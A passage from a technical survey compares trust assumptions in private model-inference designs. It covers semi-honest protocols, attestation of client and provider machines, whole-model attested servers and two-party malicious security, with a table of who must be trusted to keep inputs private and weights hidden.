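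*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) combines attestation with semi-honest assumptions. The client's prompts go to an attested virtual machine in the cloud, which is restricted so that the client cannot use it to extract the model. The design assumes that the cloud company follows the protocol because customers would leave if they detected tampering. Attestation strengthens this argument for software tampering, because altering the program changes its attested measurement. It does little for physical attacks, which the design's threat model excludes and which customers could not detect.

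The next table compares what each arrangement asks the parties to trust, apart from the cryptography and the software itself.

| Arrangement | To keep the input private | To keep the weights from the client |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest protocol | The provider's conduct | The client's conduct |
| Semi-honest protocol with an attested client | The provider's conduct | The chip maker and whoever holds the client's machine |
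| Semi-honest protocol with both sides attested | The chip makers and whoever holds the provider's machine, or the provider's conduct | The chip makers and whoever holds the client's machine, or the client's conduct |
| Whole model on an attested server | The chip maker and whoever holds the server | Nobody, because the client receives only answers |
| Malicious security with two parties | Nobody else | Nobody else |

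Malicious security has the shortest list because each side relies only on the mathematics and on its own computer.

Attesting both sides also makes a hardware failure less damaging. If someone steals the signing key for a server that runs the whole model, clients will send the thief their readable scans. If the server runs Delphi instead, the thief receives only masked values and has to alter the protocol's messages to learn more.
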